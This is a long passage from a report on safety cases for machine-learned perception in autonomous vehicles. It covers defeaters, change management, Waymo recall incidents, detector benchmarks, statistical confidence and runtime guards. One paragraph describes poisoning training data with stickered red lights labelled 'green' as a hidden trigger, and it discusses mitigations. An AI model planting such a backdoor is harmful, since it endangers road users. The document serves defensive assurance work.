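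In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, rewards and penalties form part of the specification, and they can also be badly defined. If a planning program is rewarded for finishing journeys quickly and the penalty for near misses is too small, it may learn to drive dangerously close to people.

### Requirements that are hard to trace, allocate or test

Bloomfield and colleagues used three defeaters from the requirements workshop as a worked example. They attached the defeaters to the claim that the requirements are well-defined, then redrew the diagram to show how developers could answer them. The answers are suggestions and are not supported by test results.

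One defeater is that developers cannot trace a requirement into a learned component. They can link it to training images and test cases, but not to the weights that implement it, so they can show that the detector handles certain examples but not that it meets the requirement in general. The team suggests linking more tests and simulations to the requirement, and rewriting the requirement to state which cases the component can and cannot detect. Extra tests provide evidence about the network's behaviour, not traceability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the tests represent real use.

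Another defeater is that developers may struggle to allocate the vehicle's requirements between learned and conventional parts, because they have to do so before they know how well the detector will perform. It may turn out better than expected in some respects and worse in others. Developers can add a guard to cover some of the shortfall, or change the requirement to something the detector can achieve.

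A weaker requirement for one component has consequences elsewhere. Suppose the developers wanted the detector to find people 40 metres away, but it manages only 25. If the vehicle takes one second to react, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and must stop three metres short of the person, its speed v in metres per second has to satisfy:

v + v²/6 ≤ detection distance − 3

This allows about 44 kilometres an hour at 40 metres and about 32 at 25 metres. The claim about the detector is now easier to support, but the case also needs a claim that the vehicle keeps to the lower speed, and the army has to accept slower deliveries.

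The remaining defeater is that test cases are hard to derive from broad requirements. Adelard gives "always yield to traffic on the left" as an example of an informally worded requirement. A tester would have to decide whether a stationary lorry with its engine running counts as traffic. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing and better requirements, and point out that trying to write a test can reveal what is wrong with a requirement. Developers could remove this defeater entirely by rewriting each requirement until testers agree on what counts as passing. They could not entirely remove the traceability problem this way, because it comes from how neural networks work.

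### When a defeater shrinks but does not disappear

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that in each of these examples developers may not be "completely removing the defeater". Developers may reduce its impact on the case, or change the claim to one they can support. The team compares this with the existing practice of listing requirements a system fails to meet, with reasons why overall safety does not suffer. It adds that developers must explain any new limitations to the duty holder and the vehicle's users.

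Developers can satisfy the indefeasibility criterion by changing the claim, because Bloomfield and Rushby consider a defeater defeated if developers adjust the system or its case to negate it. In the braking example, the detector's failures beyond 25 metres do not defeat a claim that covers only the first 25 metres, provided that the argument includes the speed limit.

The American robotaxi company Waymo did something similar in 2026, when it recalled its software because a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. In effect, it narrowed the conditions in which it claimed the cars could drive safely. Because the defect remained, a safety case for this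 interim period would need evidence that the new restrictions kept cars away from flooded roads.

The criterion requires a conscious decision about the doubt that remains after a defeater's impact has been reduced. The templates include a "confidence calculation" for this, in which assessors combine their original confidence in a claim with the doubts raised against it. Bloomfield and colleagues call how to do this "very much a research topic", and in many cases they expect a qualitative judgement that the doubts are no longer significant.

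Under the stricter Assurance 2.0 rule on unresolved defeaters, developers who ran 1,000 extra tests to answer the traceability defeater would have to explain the result. They could argue that the tests make traceability unnecessary for this claim, narrow the claim to what the tests cover, or record the remaining uncertainty as a residual doubt and justify accepting it. The redrawn diagram in the templates turns the defeaters into ordinary supporting claims, so a reviewer who saw only the diagram could not tell which option the developers had chosen. The developers would have to explain their choice in the accompanying text.

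*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a new category of residual doubt, "contextual doubt", for assumptions about a system's operating environment. It suggests monitoring the safety case during operation as one way to manage these doubts. This matters for a vehicle because assumptions that were reasonable at deployment may later become false.

### Keeping the case valid after a change

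The transport vehicle could become less safe without any change to its software. The site might introduce a type of trailer that the detector has never seen, or operate many more autonomous vehicles at once. People might learn that the vehicle always stops and start walking in front of it. In their work on TIGARS, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that before a vehicle enters service, people need confidence in how it will adapt to such changes.

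The defence templates develop this part of the case using an international standard on open systems dependability, which concerns systems whose surroundings and purposes keep changing. The claim that the vehicle will continue to meet its requirements depends on three others:

- The agreed changes are adequate. Developers apply the same tests as they did to the original requirements and assess how each change affects the rest of the vehicle. A modified detector may need extra protection from its guards, for example.
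- Developers implement the changes adequately and deploy them correctly. They must also update the assurance case and get it approved again.
- The organisation has adequate infrastructure for managing change. It must respond immediately to an attack or a failed component, handle security updates over a longer period, and adapt to new regulations over a longer period still.

The infrastructure may also have to change, and so may the procedures for changing it. To keep the argument from continuing forever, the team limits it to changes in the procedures for updating the vehicle and its supporting infrastructure. The team also asks developers to consider the risk of not updating the vehicle, because delaying a fix for a critical flaw can be more dangerous than installing it.

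After retraining or modifying an algorithm, developers would run regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. An overall score is not enough, because a retrained network can improve on average and still make new errors, as happened in the TIGARS experiment. Developers would also need to list the new errors and check whether any contributes to a hazard.

Results from an earlier version can also lose their relevance. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct. Suppose engineers validated the oracle on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. Without more information, the old validation is no evidence that the oracle can judge results against the changed requirements. The validation result would be equally likely whether or not it could, so the Kemeny–Oppenheim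 measure is zero. The same could happen with the transport vehicle's test images. If the detector must now distinguish the new trailer from a parked car, but both are labelled "vehicle" in the old images, a good score on those images is no evidence that it can.

Because the effects of changing a learned component are hard to predict, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing a new version to a few vehicles first. How much this reveals depends on how rare the new errors are. Suppose ten vehicles each make 20 journeys a day for a week, which gives 1,400 journeys. If the update causes a dangerous error on one journey in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one is:

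1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.75

If the error occurs on one journey in 10,000, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the trial journeys resemble those of the whole fleet. A trial held during a dry week would not detect errors that occur only in rain.

A phased release creates risks of its own. Vehicles running different software operate together for a time, so developers need to show that the versions interact safely. The people around the first vehicles are also exposed to any faults that the tests missed. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off when a new system first operates under restrictions. They think the knowledge gained may make a temporary increase in risk acceptable, but that developers would probably need a quantitative model to justify it.

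One worked example in the change template concerns the claim that developers have implemented changes correctly, with separate doubts for conventional and learned components. The doubt about conventional changes no longer applies, so the developers can hide it on the diagram while keeping it on record. The doubt about re-verifying the learned component remains as an undercutting defeater, because the new evidence may not be strong enough to rebut it.

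Under the stricter Assurance 2.0 rule, even the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe would then be unsupported. The example still shows how an update can reopen a case the duty holder has already accepted.

### A robotaxi update and stopped school buses

Another Waymo recall, from December 2025, shows how an update can make an older feature unsafe. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars drove on.

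Waymo's cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it. The car then passed the bus while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo did not specify whether the new prediction method was a learned component, but retraining a learned component could cause the same kind of problem.

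The weakness is in the claim that the agreed change was adequate. Tests of the prediction method alone might have shown only an improvement. To find the fault before release, engineers would have needed to identify the features that used the predictions and test them together in situations where an error mattered. A phased release would have helped only if the first cars had met enough stopped school buses, which they would not have done during the school holidays.

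Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its field monitoring picked up what the company later identified as the first known case. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events, and Waymo rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. Its change management process had therefore detected the problem and led to a fix, but Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to update the whole fleet.

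Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five further incidents that November, after the update. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

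These incidents are a rebutting defeater for the claim that the updated cars do not pass stopped school buses. They do not necessarily refute the narrower claim that the software no longer makes cars drive on when it classifies them as being in the way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described an incident with a different immediate cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November fix could have worked as intended without preventing this incident.

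Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers could be correct even if its cars still break the law. A safety case would have to specify whether the cars must obey the rule or only break it less often than people do, because the two claims need different evidence.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This suggests that the problem has become less common, but citations are an incomplete record. The first known event, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to one. Bus-camera footage would be stronger evidence because it can show a car passing whether or not police issue a citation.

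## A camera-based object detector: training data and measured performance

The defence templates also contain an argument for a single learned component, in this case a sensor that classifies objects in camera images using a network trained on labelled pictures. The argument is meant to support the claim "Sensor has property P", where P is whatever the vehicle's safety analysis requires, such as finding people on the track ahead. Like the rest of the templates, this argument has no evidence of its own, so Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate it with figures from published experiments on other systems.

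### Evidence from development and from trials

Developers first separate the network's performance from that of the rest of the sensor. Engineers already know how to test a camera for heat, humidity and electrical faults, so the difficult claim is that the network meets its object-recognition requirements. Two branches of the argument support this claim, one about how the developers built the detector and one about how it performs in trials.

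The development branch contains claims that the algorithm suits the task, the software platform and tools are trustworthy, and the data are adequate. Another claim is that competent staff followed a sound training process and got the right results from it. Published papers and earlier use can support the choice of algorithm. TIGARS's code analysis of YOLO is an example of evidence about the platform.

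For the other branch, Bloomfield and colleagues describe four kinds of trial: a fully virtual test, real hardware in an artificial environment, a vehicle on a test track, and a vehicle on public roads. Each is more realistic than the one before but gives testers less control. Testers can simulate a child running into the road a thousand times, but on a public road they can't choose what happens, can rarely repeat it, and may struggle to find out why the detector failed. One defeater for this branch is that the trials never reach the critical situations. The suggested response is to recreate known incidents and deliberately sample rare cases.

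A side claim joins the two branches by defining how to combine confidence from development with confidence from trials. The team calls it "extremely important and technically challenging". Development gives an initial degree of belief in the sensor, which the trials raise or lower. Bayesian statistics is one way to calculate the result.

Both branches can contain the same mistake. Suppose the same company labels the training images and the trial recordings, using instructions that omit people in wheelchairs. The detector misses wheelchair users, but the trial labels also leave them out, so both branches look sound. Combining the branches as independent evidence would then give too much confidence in the detector.

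### Doubts about the data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose evidence against most of the data defeaters they list. This evidence can often remove doubts about the dataset itself, which developers can inspect, but it can usually only reduce doubts about how the dataset compares with the world.

Unchecked labels are the easiest problem to settle. The proposed evidence is guidance for the people who draw the boxes and extra checks of their work. If inspectors examine 1,000 randomly chosen labels and find no errors, the calculation used for the red-light test gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all labels are wrong. That removes the doubt for most purposes, provided that inspectors can recognise an error. The position of a box is harder to judge than its label. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.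 Even after training, people find it hard to distinguish values between 0.3 and 0.7.

Overtraining means that a network has learned its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. The templates propose tests to detect this and a justified split between training, validation and test data. Such tests can rule out overtraining only if the test images have played no part in any earlier decision. Jensen, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2017), in *Evaluating State-of-the-art Object Detector on Challenging Traffic Light Data*, trained YOLOv2 to find traffic lights in San Diego. They saved the network after every 1,000 rounds of training, up to 80,000, and reported results for the version with the highest recall on the test video. Because the test video helped to choose the network, the published score is probably a little too high, and a safety case would need a result from a new recording.

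Developers can calculate how many test examples a claim needs and collect them, which removes the doubt about whether there is enough test data. Nobody has a comparable formula for training data. Adding more can reduce the doubt, but the effect depends on what the new images show. Jensen and colleagues started with about 14,000 training frames from San Diego. When they added 11,000 frames from Paris, recall on the San Diego test video fell slightly. When they instead added 6,900 frames from another San Diego sequence, recall rose to 87 per cent.

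Poor diversity has a similar remedy. Developers can collect new kinds of image or alter existing ones, while making sure that the network can still learn from the result. If a reviewer objects that the data contain no night scenes, the developers can collect some. They still can't be sure that the data are diverse enough, because they can add only the variety that somebody has thought of. Altering images also has limits. For example, darkening a daytime photograph does not add the glare of oncoming headlights.

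A network can also learn to rely on features that merely accompany an object. If most of the red lights in the training data appear above a queue of cars, the detector may partly depend on the cars' brake lights and miss a red light on an empty road. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reviewing the data when setting requirements, justifying how the team acquired the data, and comparing how often different features occur in different data sets. Tests with red lights on empty roads would show whether the detector has this problem. Developers can reduce the broader doubt but not remove it, because they can compare only the features they choose to measure.

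Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data. An attacker might add pictures of red traffic lights with a small sticker, labelled "green". Ordinary tests would not expose this, because ordinary lights don't have the sticker. The templates list poisoning as a defeater but omit it from their table of mitigations. Access controls and digital fingerprints could show that nobody changed the files after the developers received them. The developers would still have to trust whoever assembled the images, so some doubt would remain.

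Finally, the test data may not match the conditions in which the detector is used. The proposed evidence includes comparisons between datasets, regular reassessment and continued collection of new images. These reduce the doubt but don't remove it, because nobody can collect images of future road conditions. Developers can also narrow the claim to conditions for which they have data. Published results on traffic lights show how much a mismatch can matter.

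### What a benchmark score can support

The templates use YOLOv3 as their example detector, which dates from 2018 and is now several generations old. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest claims that different kinds of test result might support. They call these claims "rather speculative" and use them to illustrate the gap between the usual measurements and those a safety case needs.

On COCO, a public set of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare detectors, YOLOv3 processed at least 20 images per second with a mean average precision of at least 0.5. A detector gives every box a confidence value, and developers set a threshold below which boxes are discarded. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more objects but also makes more false detections. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and the mean is taken over the classes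 of object. A vehicle uses only one threshold at a time, so two detectors could have the same average precision even if one missed twice as many people at the threshold its developers had chosen.

The team uses the COCO result to claim only that YOLOv3 can detect relevant objects at 20 images per second on representative hardware. The result is also some evidence that the software is good quality and that developers could retrain it for a new setting. It is unlikely to support a claim about how well the detector finds people on a military track, because COCO's photographs probably do not resemble that setting.

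Measured speed transfers more easily between settings, because the network does roughly the same arithmetic whatever the image shows. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019) ran YOLOv3 on a research car's computer in Brazil. The network took 47 milliseconds per image, or about 21 images per second.

In the other result, YOLOv3 reached a recall of at least 0.87 and a precision of at least 0.85 after training on traffic-light images. The suggested claim is that it correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. Two further claims are that the lights in the data are representative of those in the operating environment and that retraining has not made the detector worse.

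Even this modest claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, because it is about the share of images, whereas recall is the share of lights detected. Suppose 100 images each show two lights and the detector finds 174 of the 200, a recall of 0.87. If the 26 misses are in 26 different images, the detector has found both lights in only 74 per cent of images. If they are in 13 images, it has found both lights in 87 per cent of images and neither light in the other 13 per cent.

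Bloomfield and colleagues do not name the source of the two figures. Possatti and colleagues measured similar values for YOLOv3, using a training set and a test set that both included German traffic lights. They also tried the same network, at the same threshold, on test images from San Diego and from the Brazilian city of Vitória:

| Test images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| German cities | 86.5% | 88.6% |
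| San Diego | 54.8% | 66.5% |
| Vitória | 57.2% | 69.5% |

The training data contained no images from Vitória, so a safety case for a car there could not rely on the German figures. Even for the same detector, the side claim that the data are representative would be false. The San Diego result is more troubling because the training data included nearly 38,000 labelled lights from that city's dataset, and even this did not guarantee good performance there.

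The 0.87 could also have come from Jensen and colleagues, who reported a recall of 87.4 per cent for a configuration they labelled "YOLO V3 0". The label refers to their third training set-up, and the network was YOLOv2. If the figure came from there, the example claim names the wrong detector.

### Traffic lights in Vitória

A map can improve a detector's results. The Brazilian car stored the positions of the traffic lights that applied to its route. Within 100 metres of a light, the software calculated where it should appear in the camera image, discarded detections too far from that point, and used the colour of the nearest remaining one. If none remained, it reported the light as "off", and the car prepared to stop. Because the map removed most false detections, Possatti and colleagues could lower the detector's threshold and find more lights.

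Bloomfield and colleagues use this test to make another speculative claim, that the system "correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitoria with confidence 60%". They add that the car must drive itself only within the city and with up-to-date maps. They say the system identified every light in the test, but they do not show how they arrived at 60%.

A simple calculation shows how little evidence such a claim needs. Suppose the system identifies exactly 95 per cent of lights. The chance that it gets n randomly chosen lights right is 0.95ⁿ. To claim at least 95 per cent with 60 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 40 per cent:

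0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.40

Eighteen lights are enough, since 0.95¹⁸ is about 0.397. A system that only just fell short of the claim would still pass the test about two times in five. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires 59 lights.

The actual test probably had fewer than 18 separate lights or groups of lights. All five test drives were on one avenue. Possatti and colleagues do not give the number of lights, but they list five approaches for the four shorter drives. The remaining drive ran the length of the avenue, covering the same stretches in a different lane. Five successful approaches would support the 95 per cent claim with only 23 per cent confidence, because 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. At 60 per cent confidence, the same five approaches would support a claim of about 83 per cent.

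An appendix to the templates also reports that the system identified 96 per cent of red lights within 100 metres. This appears to be a percentage of video frames, because the Brazilian results contain 4,105 frames with a relevant red light and the system was right in 3,937 of them (96 per cent). At the camera's 16 frames per second, 4,105 frames is just over four minutes of video, and almost a third of the frames came from a single approach. Successive frames of one red light are very similar, so thousands of them provide far less evidence than thousands of lights would.

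The calculation also assumes that the tested lights are a random sample from the city. But the researchers chose this avenue because drivers at some of its junctions see several lights that may show different signals, and they excluded bad weather and varied lighting. The measured performance could therefore be worse than the city average at noon and better than the city average on a wet night.

The claim also needs a definition of "correctly identifies". If one correct reading in time to stop is enough, all five listed approaches succeeded. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 46 metres to stop, given the one-second reaction time and braking rate used earlier for the transport vehicle. The first correct reading came at least 84 metres from the light at the lower threshold and at least 59 metres from it at the higher threshold.

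The system read red as green in 13 frames, 12 of them on the long drive, so the test included failures if the definition also forbids this mistake. Possatti and colleagues say the errors on that drive happened for brief moments, far from one red light. A single failed light would raise the number needed for the original claim from 18 to 40. Most of the other errors were safer, because the system reported the light as "off" and the car would have slowed down. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest a separate claim about how often the system mistakes red for green.

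Some of the recorded errors came from mistakes in the labels. On one drive, a lorry hid the light and the system reported it as "off". The person labelling the video had not marked the light as hidden, so the comparison counted a reasonable answer as an error. This is the defeater about unchecked labels, and rewatching the video is enough to resolve it.

The evidence supports the much narrower claim that, on four stretches of one avenue, in the recorded conditions and with a current map, the system gave the right answer in 96 per cent of frames that showed a relevant red light within 100 metres. Extending this claim to the whole city would require data on more lights, chosen from across its districts and recorded at different times of day.

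### From failures per image to failures per encounter

Test results give the share of objects missed in a set of images, but the duty holder wants to know how often the vehicle will meet a person and fail to detect them in time. That frequency depends on how many images each encounter provides and, as the four-image calculation for the transport vehicle showed, on whether the misses cluster.

Measuring recall per image gives the most weight to the longest encounters. Suppose a test video shows 99 people standing at the kerb, each visible in 100 images, and one child who runs out and is visible in five. If the detector finds everyone at the kerb in every image but never finds the child, its recall is 99.95 per cent, even though it failed in the one encounter where the car needed to brake hard.

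Bloomfield and colleagues give some evidence against the usual hope that a person missed in one image will be found in the next. It comes from software that tracks pedestrians through video. In one benchmark, the best tracker they list had a recall of about 76 per cent. If its misses were independent, the chance of finding a person in fewer than four out of 20 images would be about one in 50 million. But 22 per cent of the tracked objects were "mostly lost", meaning that the software followed them for less than a fifth of the time they were in view. Many of these may have been too distant or too well hidden to matter to a car, but the published figures do not show how many. Until someone separates out the dangerous cases, the results weaken any argument that multiplies the miss rate by itself for each new image.

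A detection that counts as correct can also mislead the vehicle. Tests commonly accept a box if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5, so a box with the right shape but half the right area can pass. If the vehicle estimated distance from the height of that box, it would place a person who was 20 metres away at 28 metres. A box with an overlap of 0.4 counts as a miss, although the car might well brake in response to it.

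Some example claims in the templates come closer to what a safety case needs, such as that the system detects all red lights from beyond the vehicle's stopping distance, or that it identifies 80 per cent of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. Both claims are speculative, and the pedestrian claim leaves out anyone visible for less than a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in one second. A better test would check, for each recorded encounter, whether the detector found the person early enough for the car to stop. Developers would then need to know how often each kind of encounter occurs in service.

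Bloomfield and colleagues list the difficulty of comparing and combining performance metrics as a separate defeater. The only mitigation they suggest is further research.

### Newer detectors in unfamiliar conditions

Detectors have improved greatly since YOLOv3, but a mismatch between training and use can still cause large losses. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 driving images, all taken on clear days. They then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness without further training. For YOLO11m, one of the two strongest, the mean average precision changed as follows:

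| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.68 |
| Fog | 0.69 |
| Rain | 0.52 |
| Snow | 0.52 |
| Night | 0.32 |

The images of bad weather and darkness came from a different dataset, so the losses may partly reflect a change of camera or location. The fog result suggests that this change alone did not reduce performance much. At night, the detector's recall for people fell from 55 to 36 per cent while its precision stayed at about 74 per cent, which means it missed a larger share of people but its detections were nearly as reliable as before.

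These figures show what happens when training data lack diversity. A developer who planned to drive at night would train on night images, so the figures do not show the best that current detectors can do at night. Some of the test data were also too scarce for firm conclusions. The night images contained only 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five, so its true recall for trucks at night could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent.

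One possible response is to adjust the threshold for each condition. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried this with YOLOv8x, which they did not retrain. They allowed the detector to miss an average of 20 per cent of the objects in an image. If R is the average share that it misses in n calibration images, they chose the highest threshold that satisfies:

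[n / (n + 1)] × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

With 100 calibration images, R can be at most 0.192, slightly below 0.2 to allow for the limited sample. The method then guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is no more than 20 per cent, if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions. This assumption is the side claim about representative data in mathematical form.

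When Taylor and colleagues set the threshold on clear days and used it at night, the detector missed between 28 and 36 per cent of objects. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought the figure back to 20 per cent, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for all of those false alarms, and a detector that misses one object in five would not be safe by itself.

Changes much smaller than nightfall can also affect a detector's performance. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reports how six detectors, all trained on one traffic-light dataset, performed on a portable signal of the kind used at roadworks. Every detector had an average precision of at least 0.97 for green, but the scores for red ranged from 0.232 to 0.997. The detectors were three pairs of related networks, and the larger network in each pair did worse on red. These results support the developers' decision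 in the invented camera case to make a separate claim for temporary signals, because a good score on ordinary traffic lights would have been poor evidence for portable ones.

A bigger network is therefore no substitute for testing in the intended setting. *SULAND v2* (2026) found the same in a military application, detecting landmines on the ground. All the detectors it compared lost accuracy on images from outside their training conditions, and the larger versions were not consistently better. The most robust detector's mean average precision fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

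Mahin and colleagues compared YOLO11m's confidence values with how often its boxes were correct. The average difference was 2.1 percentage points on clear days and 1.4 at night, so by this measure the detector was better calibrated at night, even though it missed far more people then. The measure covers only the boxes the detector produces, and a person it misses has no box and therefore no confidence value that could warn of the error.

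Uncertainty measures can also fail to flag unfamiliar images. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested detectors on images very unlike their training photographs, including tattoos. One detector, RT-DETRx, lost about 69 per cent of its mean average precision on the tattoos, yet its estimated uncertainty varied only slightly across kinds of image. Tattoos are not a road hazard, but the result is a reason to doubt that estimated uncertainty will reveal when a vehicle has left the conditions covered by the detector's training data.

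## A learned sensor checked by runtime guards

Developers who cannot show that a detector is good enough by itself can add guards that check it while the vehicle is moving. Bloomfield and colleagues call this arrangement a safety monitor, and the defence templates include an argument for it. Nuclear power stations have separate protection systems for the same reason, and most financial exchanges have mechanisms to prevent extreme price movements.

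The top claim is that the sensor and its monitor together have the property the vehicle needs, such as finding people in time to stop. Three claims support it:

- The sensor has its required property. The argument about training data and trials supports this claim.
- The guards detect when the sensor may be leaving its permitted envelope, a region of operation that is both safe and useful.
- The recovery function then takes effective action, for example by slowing the vehicle down.

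A side claim has to show that these parts together provide the required property. Bloomfield and colleagues see "nothing remarkable" in the structure of the argument and say most of the difficulty lies in this side claim. Even if the guard raised every alarm it should and the brakes obeyed every command, the vehicle could still hit someone if the alarm came too late.

None of these claims has evidence from a real vehicle. The templates suggest supporting the claims about the guards with modelling, analysis and tests. They leave the recovery claim undeveloped because the team assumed conventional engineering methods could support it.

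### How the burden of proof moves

Suppose again that the duty holder for the transport vehicle tolerates one missed person in 100,000 encounters. Without a monitor, the developers would need about 300,000 encounters without a miss to claim this with 95 per cent confidence. If the guards and recovery function deal with 99 out of every 100 sensor failures, the sensor can fail in one encounter in 1,000:

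P(both fail) = P(sensor fails) × P(monitor fails | sensor fails) = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now 3,000 clean encounters are enough for the claim about the sensor. The claim about the monitor is harder to test, because it concerns only the encounters in which the sensor has failed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor handles 99 per cent of failures, the developers need to see it handle 299 failures without missing one. If the sensor fails once in 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters, which is as much testing as before. Staged scenes would produce failures faster, but the developers would then need a side claim that the monitor handles real failures as well as staged ones.

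A monitor therefore saves effort only if the developers have reasons other than testing to trust it. This helps explain why Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery function. Engineers can write down what a simple guard should do, read its code and sometimes prove it correct. The team wants more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and warns that learned guards might be impossible to verify.

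The claim about the sensor still matters. If the detector failed in one encounter in 100, the same monitor would let through one missed person in 10,000 encounters.

### Environment, health and behaviour guards

The templates describe guards of three kinds, each of which needs its own claims about feasibility, requirements and implementation:

- An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the sensor. Some differences are easy to measure, such as when a photocell shows that it is too dark to fly a drone. Subtler ones, such as light rain combined with low sun, may require several measurements, and the guard has to combine them before they are out of date.
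- A health guard checks the state of the learned component. It might look for unusual patterns of activity inside the network, an overloaded processor, or an answer that small changes to the image would alter.
- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against limits. It could reject a reported pedestrian who has moved 30 metres between two images, or enforce a lower speed limit in bad weather.

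Bloomfield and colleagues think behaviour guards suit whole vehicles better than individual learned components, whose acceptable outputs are hard to define. The guard also has no box to check when a detector misses someone. Over a longer period, a behaviour guard can still reveal some faults. If the detector reports half as many people as it used to, either the site has changed or the detector no longer suits it.

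Simple limits do not cover subtle changes in the environment or in a network's health, so the templates use confidence measures for these. A confidence measure estimates how far to trust a network's answer to a particular input. One study found more than 50 such measures just for judging depth from a pair of images. Developers need to know exactly what a measure responds to, as two of the measures in the templates show.

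### Training a network to produce a confidence value

One method, which the team suggests for an environment guard, trains the network to produce a confidence value c between 0 and 1 along with its prediction P. During training, the developers know the true answer T, and they adjust the prediction to:

cP + (1 − c)T

They then calculate the network's error from the adjusted prediction. If c is 1, the prediction is unchanged. If c is low, the true answer replaces most of it and the error shrinks. Training on this error alone would push c to zero for every image, so the developers add a penalty for low confidence.

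In an invented example, an image shows a person, so T is 1. The error is −ln(adjusted prediction), and the penalty is −0.5 ln(c).

| Prediction P | Confidence c | Adjusted prediction | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.985 | 0.62 |

Training reduces the figure in the last column, so it pushes confidence down for the poor prediction and up for the good one. T is unknown on the road, but the network still produces c, and a guard can respond when c is low. Published experiments suggest that c is often low for inputs unlike the training data.

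The value of c depends on the weight of the penalty, which the developers adjust during training to keep the total penalty near a target, so a c of 0.9 does not mean the answer is right nine times out of ten. The developers therefore have to find a safe threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever they change the network.

The same network computes both P and c, so a gap in its training data could make both wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore doubt that learned confidence is diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own. Using it as one also conflicts with their decision to keep machine learning out of the guards, because even a simple guard would depend on a number from the network it was checking.

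### Testing whether an answer is stable

Attribution-based confidence, which the team suggests for a health guard, measures whether small changes to an input alter the answer. It requires no change to the network and works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image, and calculate how much each feature of the real image contributed to the network's answer. Call the value of feature j xⱼ and its contribution Aⱼ.
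2. Make altered copies of the image. In each copy, replace feature j with its baseline value with probability |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σ|Aₖ/xₖ|, so that the most influential features change most often.
3. Run the network on every copy. The confidence is the share of copies that produce the original answer.

Suppose the network classifies an image as "person" and the developers make 200 copies. If the network still classifies 190 of them as "person", the confidence is 0.95. If it does so for only 110, the confidence is 0.55, and the image is probably close to the boundary between two answers.

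Suppose the camera sees a type of trailer absent from the training data, and the network classifies it as a building. If the image is far from any boundary, all 200 copies may produce "building", which gives a confidence of 1. The method detects unstable answers, so it can miss an answer that is stable but wrong. There is some evidence that it also detects unfamiliar inputs, but Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that this holds in every application and recommend also using a separate environment guard.

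The copies also take time to process. At the speed of YOLOv3 on the Brazilian research car, 200 runs in sequence would take more than nine seconds, and even 20 would take almost one second, though faster or parallel hardware would help. The method assumes a classifier that gives one answer per input, so developers would have to adapt it to a detector that draws several boxes.

### Doubts about the guards and the recovery function

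A guard that only checks limits cannot detect an error within them. If a person is 20 metres away and the detector's box places them at 28 metres, both distances are plausible. A slight change in the image could switch the output from one to the other without triggering an alarm. The templates propose clearer operating requirements, more testing and restrictions on use. These reduce the doubt but do not remove it, because the guard still cannot determine which distance is right. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore also suggest comparing each sensor's output with the predictions of the vehicle's world model.

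Another defeater is that nobody has properly validated a guard's confidence measure. Some measures have mathematical proofs, but the proofs depend on assumptions, such as new images coming from the same conditions as the old ones. The team recommends independent review and expects that testing a guard may require more varied data than testing the detector.

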